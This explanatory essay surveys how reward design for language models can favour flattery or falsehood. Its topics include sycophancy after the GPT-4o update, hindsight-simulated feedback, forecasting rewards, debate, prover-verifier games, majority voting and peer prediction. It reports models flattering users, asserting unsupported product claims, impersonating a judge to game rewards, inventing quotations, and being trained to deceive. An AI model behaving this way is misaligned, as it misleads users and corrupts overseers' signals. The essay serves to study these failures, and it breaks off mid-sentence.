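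Adding one reward can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer still leads by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights or separate tests of each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

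Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by placing a short profile of the user directly before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average. It rose by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The study used invented users and questions designed to provoke agreement, so real rates could be quite different.

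Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also gave good results, because they liked the new model. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which largely repeated the measure that training had just raised, so it was unlikely to reveal that users liked the answers for the wrong reasons. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

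Afterwards the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

### What flattery does to the person who likes it

The customer in the shop eventually finds out whether the television has 8K, but someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may never find out so clearly whether the advice was right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 leading models on thousands of requests for advice, descriptions of conflicts and statements about harmful plans. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The conflicts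 came from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

In one case described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked on Reddit whether that was wrong. The most popular reply was that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed the park and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

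Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where they were at fault and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. The supportive model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

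Participants who received support rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right than those who received criticism, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. The supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

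Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the supportive model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A company might use any of these measures as a reward or to test a new version, and the model that made people less willing to apologise scored higher on all of them.

The experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So they don't show how much the supportive model changed people's views by itself, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They also measured intentions and letters, not later behaviour. Accuracy on moral questions was judged against the consensus of Reddit users, who heard only one side of each conflict and may be wrong about it.

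### Training for warmth

Developers may want an assistant to sound kind without agreeing with everything. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this is possible. They took real conversations, had a language model rewrite the assistant's replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models to imitate the results. They used no reward and did not ask the models to agree with users.

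The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user felt down and thought the Earth was flat, and the model sympathized and agreed. The models mostly did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed a problem.

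As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This suggests that the warm style caused the extra errors, perhaps because people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that just telling two models to be warm also raised their error rates by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, though less consistently than training did.

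*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes how much of the damage comes from warmth. Based on controls that used the same data, it attributes much of the decline after this kind of training to the unfamiliar conversations rather than the warm rewriting. But the cold models learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and did not get consistently worse, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The disagreement may reflect differences between the models, datasets and tests. The two papers are closer on rewards. In the later paper, reinforcement learning for empathy made a model more empathetic, but also worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs.

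Telling a model to put accuracy first can make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where the user was wrong and others where the user deserved support. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven of them withheld deserved support more often, and about half of these new failures were severe. Adding explicit permission to be warm did not fully solve the problem.

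### Is satisfaction a legitimate aim?

People use assistants partly for enjoyment and comfort, so a company has good reason to care whether they like the results. If someone asks for a funny wedding toast, there may be no fact to check, and the best available measure is probably whether they like it. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer who ignored these ratings would miss reports of real mistakes, and one who penalised all agreement would punish the assistant for agreeing with users who are right.

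High ratings for the flattering model in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues do not show that participants would have chosen flattery if they had recognised it. Some users may prefer comfort to the truth, and overruling them could seem patronising, but these participants often described the model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" and thought they were getting an impartial opinion. The customers in the simulated shop likewise gave high ratings because they believed they had found the feature they wanted.

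The other part of the defence is that tone and content are separate, so an assistant can be both pleasant and accurate. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues provides some support for this. They varied both the verdict and the style, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The verdict changed how participants judged themselves, but the style made no significant difference. Warmth therefore did not weaken the criticism. The result also suggests that giving a sycophantic assistant a more neutral tone would not protect its users.

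A reply's tone can be changed without changing its content, but training won't necessarily separate the two. Raters judge the whole reply, so when one prefers a friendly falsehood to a blunt truth, the rating doesn't show the reward model whether the rater liked the friendliness or the falsehood. Developers could make the distinction clearer by comparing replies with the same content but different tones. They could also treat satisfaction like usefulness and reward it only among replies that pass a check, which would have to cover misleading omissions as well as accuracy. In the shop, the reward for pleasing the customer would then favour "That's a great price, but the sheet doesn't give the resolution, so check with the maker before you buy" over a curt "The sheet does not say".

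## Rewards given after the consequences are known

A customer who gives a high rating to "Yes, it has 8K" while still in the shop is rating what they expect from the television, because they haven't used it yet. A developer could instead ask for the rating after the customer has watched the television at home. This rewards one kind of durability, since a claim scores well only if people still judge it good after seeing the results.

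Liang and colleagues call a rating "foresight" feedback if it depends on what the rater expects to happen, and "hindsight" feedback if it depends on what has happened so far. Hindsight feedback is meant to stop an assistant from improving its ratings by raising the customer's hopes.

### From the answer to the outcome

Letting real customers make bad purchases for training would be slow and unfair to them, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), has four steps.

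1. The assistant answers a customer's questions about three products.
2. A simulated customer, played by a larger language model, buys one of them or leaves.
3. A world model, which is anything that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome. In the shop, the program simply reveals whether the purchased product has the feature the customer needed.
4. The simulated customer, now knowing the outcome, rates the service or says which of two shops served them better.

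Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. The researchers also calculate a "true utility" for each purchase, which they never use in training. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and 1 if it has the feature and price doesn't matter. If price does matter, the utility of a suitable product is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

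In one scenario, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860. A third costs $1,010, but its sheet does not list the resolution. An assistant trained on immediate feedback said the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

Suppose again that one in five such sets has 8K. A customer who hears "yes" and buys the cheapest set gets a utility of 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, an average of −0.6. A customer who hears "The sheet does not say" and buys the $1,438 set gets 1 if the cheapest set lacks 8K and 1,010/1,438, or about 0.70, if it has 8K, an average of 0.94. The first customer may well leave the shop happier, but will usually regret the purchase.

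Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much hindsight is enough. Suppose that each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. Comparing two assistants after N steps of consequences then misjudges the true difference between them by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

times the range of possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9, this is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. James never said how long his "long run" was, but here a developer can calculate it, given a value for γ. The bound covers consequences that the rater has not yet seen. It does not cover consequences that the simulation gets wrong.

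### Can the assistant distort the outcome?

The case for RLHS depends on the outcome being independent of what the assistant says. For example, a sales pitch can persuade a customer to buy the $1,010 set but cannot change its screen resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that this independence holds even if the assistant's own model simulates the outcome, as long as the simulation does not depend on the assistant's answer.

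That condition is easy to break. If the simulating model reads the whole conversation before it predicts how the purchase turned out, the words "It has 8K" may make it more likely to predict a sharp picture. If training also updates the simulating model along with the assistant, the assistant could gain by coming to expect good outcomes, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". A developer can prevent both problems by freezing the simulating model and showing it only the customer's choice and the product.

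Independence removes the assistant's incentive to mislead on purpose, but the simulator can still share the assistant's mistakes. Suppose it assigns 8K to 90% of such televisions, when only 20% have it. In its simulations, "yes" has an average utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the careful reply only 0.73, because the customer usually seems to have overpaid. If ratings follow these utilities, training favours the false "yes".

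A shop is easy to simulate because a product either has a feature or lacks it. A model simulating the results of medical or career advice could be wrong in many more ways.

The assistant can also mislead customers about products they don't buy. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant, trained with hindsight, said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, and its racks were adjustable, so the outcome did not expose the falsehood. The researchers call this "partial" hindsight, because the customer learns only about the product they bought. In their "oracle" version, the customer learns about all the products before giving a rating.

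### What hindsight did to satisfaction and utility

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise customers in the shop, diners choosing a restaurant and students choosing an online course. In the shop, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, to train a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on immediate feedback. The trained model received an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed. Training with partial hindsight kept ratings high and raised utility to 0.18.

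Under immediate feedback, the gap between ratings and utility was smaller with DPO, probably because DPO training, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, is less likely to turn up falsehoods that score well.

The researchers then tested two Llama 3 models, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, chose which questions to ask, read replies the model had written in advance, and decided what to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

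| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two models by immediate ratings would have found them about equally good. The participants had no money at stake, and those who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. Still, their ratings are better evidence than the simulated results, because the hindsight model had learned only from simulated customers and kept its advantage with real people. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

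Some of the honesty also carried over to other subjects. After training only on shop conversations, the hindsight models did better than the original models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, and the models trained on immediate feedback did worse. The hindsight models also did better than the immediate-feedback models on HaluEval, a test for hallucinations, and TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness.

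### Forecasts that have since resolved

Developers can score a model's forecasts against real outcomes without waiting for them by using events from after its training text ends. They give the model news from before an event, ask how likely the event is, and score the answer against what happened. Under a proper scoring rule, the model scores highest on average by giving its best estimate. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the top AI forecasting systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, the most reliable human forecasters, on geopolitics and current affairs.

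*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reported an early success. Its 14-billion-parameter model, trained on about 110,000 resolved events, matched OpenAI's much larger o1 on accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.193, and was better calibrated.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) keep the outcome independent of the forecast by having a separate, frozen model read later news and decide what happened without seeing the forecast. They argue that this model's mistakes therefore only add noise, but the forecasting model could still learn any that are predictable, as with the faulty product sheets.

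The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) from three of these projects. The second column gives the score for making an uninformed forecast every time. The last row uses a version of the score that handles events with several possible outcomes and can reach 2.

| Model and test | Uninformed forecast | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.247 | 0.179 |
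| GPT-OSS-120B, questions made from news | 0.204 (always 28.5%, the share that came true) | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, events from a prediction market | 0.771 (equal chances) | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The first row comes from *Future-as-Label*. The Qwen model was hardly better than chance before training, which cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. The second row comes from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), in which Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules. All five reward the true probability most, but calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic score and only to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

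The last row comes from *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to search for evidence as well as to forecast. The model forecast each event on several dates as news came in, and each forecast received its own score. Training raised the share of events where the outcome it rated most likely was correct from 41.6% to 50.5%. To find out why, the researchers gave different models the same articles. They found that the model had mainly learned to judge evidence better. Its forecasts were better than the original model's by about 0.06, while the articles it found improved other models' forecasts by only 0.01 to 0.02.

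This training may also make a model more honest about ordinary facts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on questions made from news improved its calibration on tests unrelated to forecasting. A workshop version of the paper also reports fewer hallucinations on the short factual questions of SimpleQA.

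### Luck

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one answer in a group forecasts 70% while another forecasts 95%. Seven times in ten the event happens, and the update favours the overconfident answer because its Brier penalty is smaller, 0.0025 against 0.09. Training still works on average, because when the event doesn't happen the overconfident answer's penalty is much larger, 0.90 against 0.49. But it takes about 54 independent questions of this kind before the average difference in penalty is twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could move it.

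Advice has the same problem. The guess "Yes, it has 8K" is true one time in five. When it is, the customer gets a utility of 1, compared with 0.70 for a customer who got the careful reply and bought the more expensive set, so training on that one purchase would reinforce the guess.

Chandak and colleagues point out that luck matters most for yes-or-no questions, where bad reasoning can easily produce the right answer. They therefore ask open questions, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. Another remedy is to score a forecast against how often similar past events happened, rather than against a single result. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) reports that removing the noise from single results made a model as well calibrated as a betting market. It also states that ordinary Brier rewards make calibration worse in practice, although the results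 in the table show that this doesn't always happen.

Training a model repeatedly on the same questions can make it overconfident. Once it has learned how an event turned out, its highest-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%, even if chance decided the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift to these extremes and suggests stopping training early. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, add that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises it.

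Standard GRPO can cause the same drift because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, this in effect trains the model towards a distorted probability. Each outcome's distorted probability is proportional to its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores when that outcome occurs. For a 70% event and a group of Brier-scored forecasts close to 70%, the scores vary 7/3 times as much if the event fails to happen. The true odds of 7/3 are therefore multiplied by 7/3, which gives a probability of about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the same calculation gives about 93%, and the forecasts keep moving towards certainty. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed which outcome the model thought likeliest, so a test of accuracy alone would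 have missed the problem.

### Delay and claims that never resolve

Questions about past events avoid the wait for an outcome, but developers have to prepare them carefully. Chandak and colleagues generated about 745,000 questions from news articles and kept 52,183. They discarded many because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and edited others because the wording revealed it. A later version of the work, *Curating the Future*, reports that training on the raw questions made forecasts worse. The questions also become less useful as newer models learn about the same events from their training text.

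*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening the models forecast up to 500 events for the next day, and the program stored their answers until it could score them. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days. But the researchers discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions because postponements, cancellations or slow reporting left them without an answer at the scheduled time. The method also limits training to claims that resolve within a day, whereas mortgage advice may take twenty years to prove good or bad.

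Discarding unresolved claims does little harm when the developer chooses the questions, because the model cannot avoid the ones it finds hard. But in conversation, an assistant chooses what to assert. Suppose it gets 1 point for a claim that turns out true, loses 1 for one that turns out false, and gets 0 for one that never resolves. A definite claim with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average. "You'll enjoy this television for years" is as empty as "Its picture is superb", but it scores better than the definite claim because later events are unlikely to count against it.

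### False claims that turn out well

In the simulated shop, 8K is an absolute requirement, so buying a set without it always counts as a bad outcome. But real customers often ask for things they turn out not to need. Suppose the assistant says that the $1,010 television has 8K when it has only 4K. The buyer sits too far away to see the difference, loves the picture and has paid $428 less than they would have for the cheapest set known to have 8K. A month later, they give the assistant five stars. Another customer was told "The sheet does not say" and bought the $1,438 set. They see much the same picture, but they remember the price and give four stars.

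Hindsight feedback would then reinforce the false claim, even if the outcome was real, the rater waited to see it and luck played no part. Waiting longer would not help if the buyer never has a reason to check the resolution. A forecasting reward would catch the error because it scores the claim itself. To score the claim in the shop example, the developer has to find out whether the screen has 8K resolution, as well as whether the customer is happy with it.

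## Rewards for claims that survive challenge and agreement

Even a rating given after the purchase can miss a false claim, so a developer may prefer to test the claim itself. An opponent could argue against it, other judges could say whether they agree, a user could question it, or readers could have years to correct it. A claim that passes one of these tests is durable in that sense, but a false claim can also pass any of them, for reasons that differ from test to test.

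### An opponent who argues back

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge, who may know less than either of them, picks the winner. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Early experiments had mixed results, and most did not train the debaters to win.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and tested their method at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems.

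1. A model solves a problem.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, reads the solution and argues against it.
3. A weaker model, which stays frozen throughout training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

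The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model rewarded from an answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with a critic, which matters more than the small difference in peaks because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

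The critic's own statements became less reliable. It was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, even when the solution was right. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when told to confirm correct solutions. When critiques had no word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Against an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

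Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned this slowly, although it could learn to recognise right answers itself. Debate therefore made the solutions more accurate but also taught the same model to make false criticisms. A developer would need to check that the model doesn't start making false claims in its ordinary answers too.

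### When the better arguer is wrong

A critic helps only if the judge uses its criticism well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible. In the television shop example, the judge should check what it is told against the product sheet.

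*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which human judges answered questions about little-known technologies. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 answered 57.6% of questions correctly, up from 41.3% before the debate. Judges who instead questioned a single adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, did not improve.

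AI judges had less consistent results. With no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for training, which needs so many verdicts that the judge will usually be a model.

Rhetoric can also decide a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. One side argued for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used longer arguments, jargon, logical fallacies or a technique that exploits first impressions. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

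The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debate might show a smaller effect. They also instructed the debaters to use the tricks. But the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues learned, without any such instruction, that length helped.

Even a careful judge can approve a false claim if both debaters rely on the same faulty evidence. If the product sheet wrongly lists 8K, a challenger who checks the claim against it will find no reason to object.

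### Solutions that are easy to check

A related method also trains the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and rewarded a "sneaky" prover when its wrong solutions convinced the verifier. Between rounds, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

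Over successive rounds, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the method also trained a more skilful deceiver. The game-trained model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss of accuracy by using one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, while a single model trained to do both reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriting model almost always keeps the original answer, so it rarely corrects a wrong one, and the verifier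 has to catch the error.

### The most common answer

Both versions of the prover-verifier game need an answer key for training. Without one, a developer can reward agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, the program treats the most common answer as correct, and each answer that matches it earns 1 point. According to *CoRE* (2026), this kind of training raised accuracy by 20.4 points across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks.

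If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads its errors across many other answers, the right answer will usually win the vote, and training will make it more common. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, training will tend to eliminate the right answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this reward leads the model to always give its most likely answer, even if that answer is false. When two answers are almost equally common, chance can decide which one takes over, because the votes come from random samples. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) analyses this process as a race between the leading answers.

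Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority voting helped only models that already specialised in mathematics. One general model improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which made its answers agree. These results may be worse than those in *CoRE* because Rahman and colleagues trained for longer and tested the models on new questions, whereas the method in *CoRE* trains on the test questions.

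Rising agreement does not show that the training is working. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that a model's answers to competition problems converged faster under majority voting than under training with the true answers, but did not become more accurate.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty source and so make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

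Discussion can also make judges less independent. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Among human judges, voting without discussion worked best, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

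### Paying for predictions of other people's answers

Peer prediction rewards an answer if it helps predict what another person or model will answer to the same question. It needs no answer key and does not simply reward agreement.

Suppose that one in five televisions has 8K, and two assistants inspect the same set separately. Each identifies its resolution correctly nine times in ten. A third model, the "expert", estimates what the second assistant will report, first without the first assistant's report and then with it. The first assistant earns

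ln(probability of the second report, given the first / probability of the second report beforehand).

Before the first assistant reports, the expert gives a 26% chance that the second will report 8K. This rises to 65% if the first reports 8K and falls to 12% if it reports 4K. The payments are therefore as follows.

| First assistant reports | Second assistant reports | Payment to the first |
|---|---|---|
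| 8K | 8K | +0.92 |
| 8K | 4K | −0.76 |
| 4K | 4K | +0.17 |
| 4K | 8K | −0.76 |

Agreement on 8K earns a larger reward than agreement on 4K because it is more surprising. If the first assistant's inspection shows 8K, the assistant earns 0.34 on average for reporting 8K and loses 0.44 on average for reporting 4K. If its inspection shows 4K, the assistant earns 0.06 for honestly reporting 4K and loses 0.56 for falsely reporting 8K. The assistant earns nothing for reporting "It has a screen" because that doesn't change the expert's estimate.

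This reward depends on other reports, not on the television itself. If both assistants copied "8K" from the same faulty sheet, the first would earn the highest reward even though its claim was false. If both always reported the opposite of what they found and the expert learned to expect this, they would earn exactly as much as honest assistants.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction. Scores from an expert with only 135 million parameters restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion. A weak expert may have an advantage here because it can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on the reports.

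The method was less reliable in other conditions. In a test with four participants and a larger expert, the scores favoured deceptive participants once they made up at least half of the group. Reliability also varied by subject. Across mathematical topics, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy (0.80), but the correlation was close to zero in the humanities (0.02) and negative for general knowledge (−0.56). The theory requires participants to share background assumptions, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that they share more of them in scientific and mathematical subjects.

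### Agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the social network X's system for adding context to posts, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its algorithm estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters who share the note's leaning, and X displays the note only if the remaining support is high enough.

A simplified version would give each side equal weight. Suppose 90 fans of one television brand and 10 fans of its rival rate two statements. All 90 fans and none of the rival's fans approve "This brand has the best picture", while 70% of each group approve "This set has 4K, not 8K". An ordinary average gives the first statement 90% and the second 70%. Equal weighting lowers the first to 50% and leaves the second at 70%.

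If a developer used such a score as a reward, an assistant would gain much less by flattering the larger group. But opposing groups can share a misconception. If both groups of fans wrongly believe that most films come in 8K, an assistant that repeats this will score well. A true claim may also score badly if one side dislikes it.

### "Are you sure?"

Users can also challenge an assistant's claims, and Claude 1.3 nearly always backed down when they did. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested two models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. After pushback, the models replaced right answers with wrong ones about 42% of the time, but corrected wrong answers only about 13% of the time.

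At these rates, a model that was initially right 60% of the time would be right only about 40% of the time after pushback. Pushback would improve accuracy only if the model was initially right less than about 24% of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that challenges without new information led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. For short factual answers, almost all the loss in accuracy came from the user suggesting a wrong answer, and little came from the user expressing disagreement.

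Rewarding a model for keeping its answer would make it just as stubborn when it was wrong as when it was right. The benchmark in *Certainty robustness* (2026) uses a better standard, that a model should hold firm when it is right but remain open to correction when it is wrong.

Rewarding the accuracy of the final answer seems to encourage a model both to keep its right answers and to correct its wrong ones, but the result depends on which answers the training program challenges. On yes-or-no questions, if 80% of the challenged answers are right, a model that never changes its mind averages 0.8 points and one that always gives way averages 0.2. If 80% are wrong, these figures reverse. In either case, the model can earn a high reward without reconsidering anything. If half of the challenged answers are right, both habits average 0.5, and the model can do better only by telling its right answers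 from its wrong ones.

Researchers have had some success training resistance alone. *Not One Belief* cites one project that reduced sycophancy by training on simple artificial examples, and another that proposed training to reduce wavering under sceptical questions. Training both resistance and self-correction may require giving the model more room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when replies had to be short, suppressing a model's tendency to give way also suppressed its self-correction. With longer replies, the two tendencies separated, and self-correction had the larger effect in most settings. Telling one model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference to either tendency. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

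### Text that lasts

Wikipedia offers a natural test of durability, because almost anyone can correct an article. In 2007, computer scientists introduced a system that raises an author's reputation when later authors keep that author's edits and lowers it when they soon undo them. A later version also estimates how much to trust each word, based on the reputations of its author and of the people who edited the surrounding text.

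The researchers found that later editors were significantly more likely to change text with low trust scores. This shows that the scores predict which text will last. It is weaker evidence that they predict accuracy, because editors also delete true statements and overlook false ones.

Some false articles on English Wikipedia have lasted for years. From 2007 to 2012, it had an article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war in Goa that never took place. The article was labelled a "good article" for most of that time. From 2012 to 2022, another article credited the electric toaster to Alan MacMasters, a Scottish inventor whom students had made up as a joke. Newspapers and books repeated the story, so a reader checking the claim could have found a second source for it.

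A claim's survival is weak evidence that it is true if few people have read the page. Suppose each reader has a one in a thousand chance of noticing and removing a false claim. The claim has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 readers, but less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000.

A developer could similarly reward an assistant for sentences that people leave unchanged when they edit its drafts. This would also reward a false specification that nobody checked, or a bland sentence that nobody had a reason to change.

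### Claims too vague to refute

All four tests favour claims that are hard to refute, and vagueness can make a claim hard to refute. If "It has 8K" is true, so is "It has 4K or better", so the second claim can't be more likely to be false. An assistant that earns a point whenever nobody refutes it therefore does best by asserting as little as possible. "It has a screen" would survive a debate, win a vote, withstand pushback and remain on Wikipedia. The philosopher Karl Popper used the same logic to argue that science can't simply be seeking the most probable theories, because a theory that rules out less is at least as probable as one that rules out more.

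A reward can also favour informative answers. Peer prediction does this automatically, and Qiu and colleagues note that it penalises answers that omit information. In a debate, a developer could give 1 point for a specific claim that survives, −1 for a specific claim that the opponent refutes, and 0 for a vague claim. An assistant with good evidence can then expect a higher score from a specific claim than from a vague one.

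The extra payment makes the quality of the challenge more important. Suppose the assistant claims "It has 8K" without evidence, which is true one time in five, and the opponent refutes a share c of the false claims and none of the true ones. The average reward is

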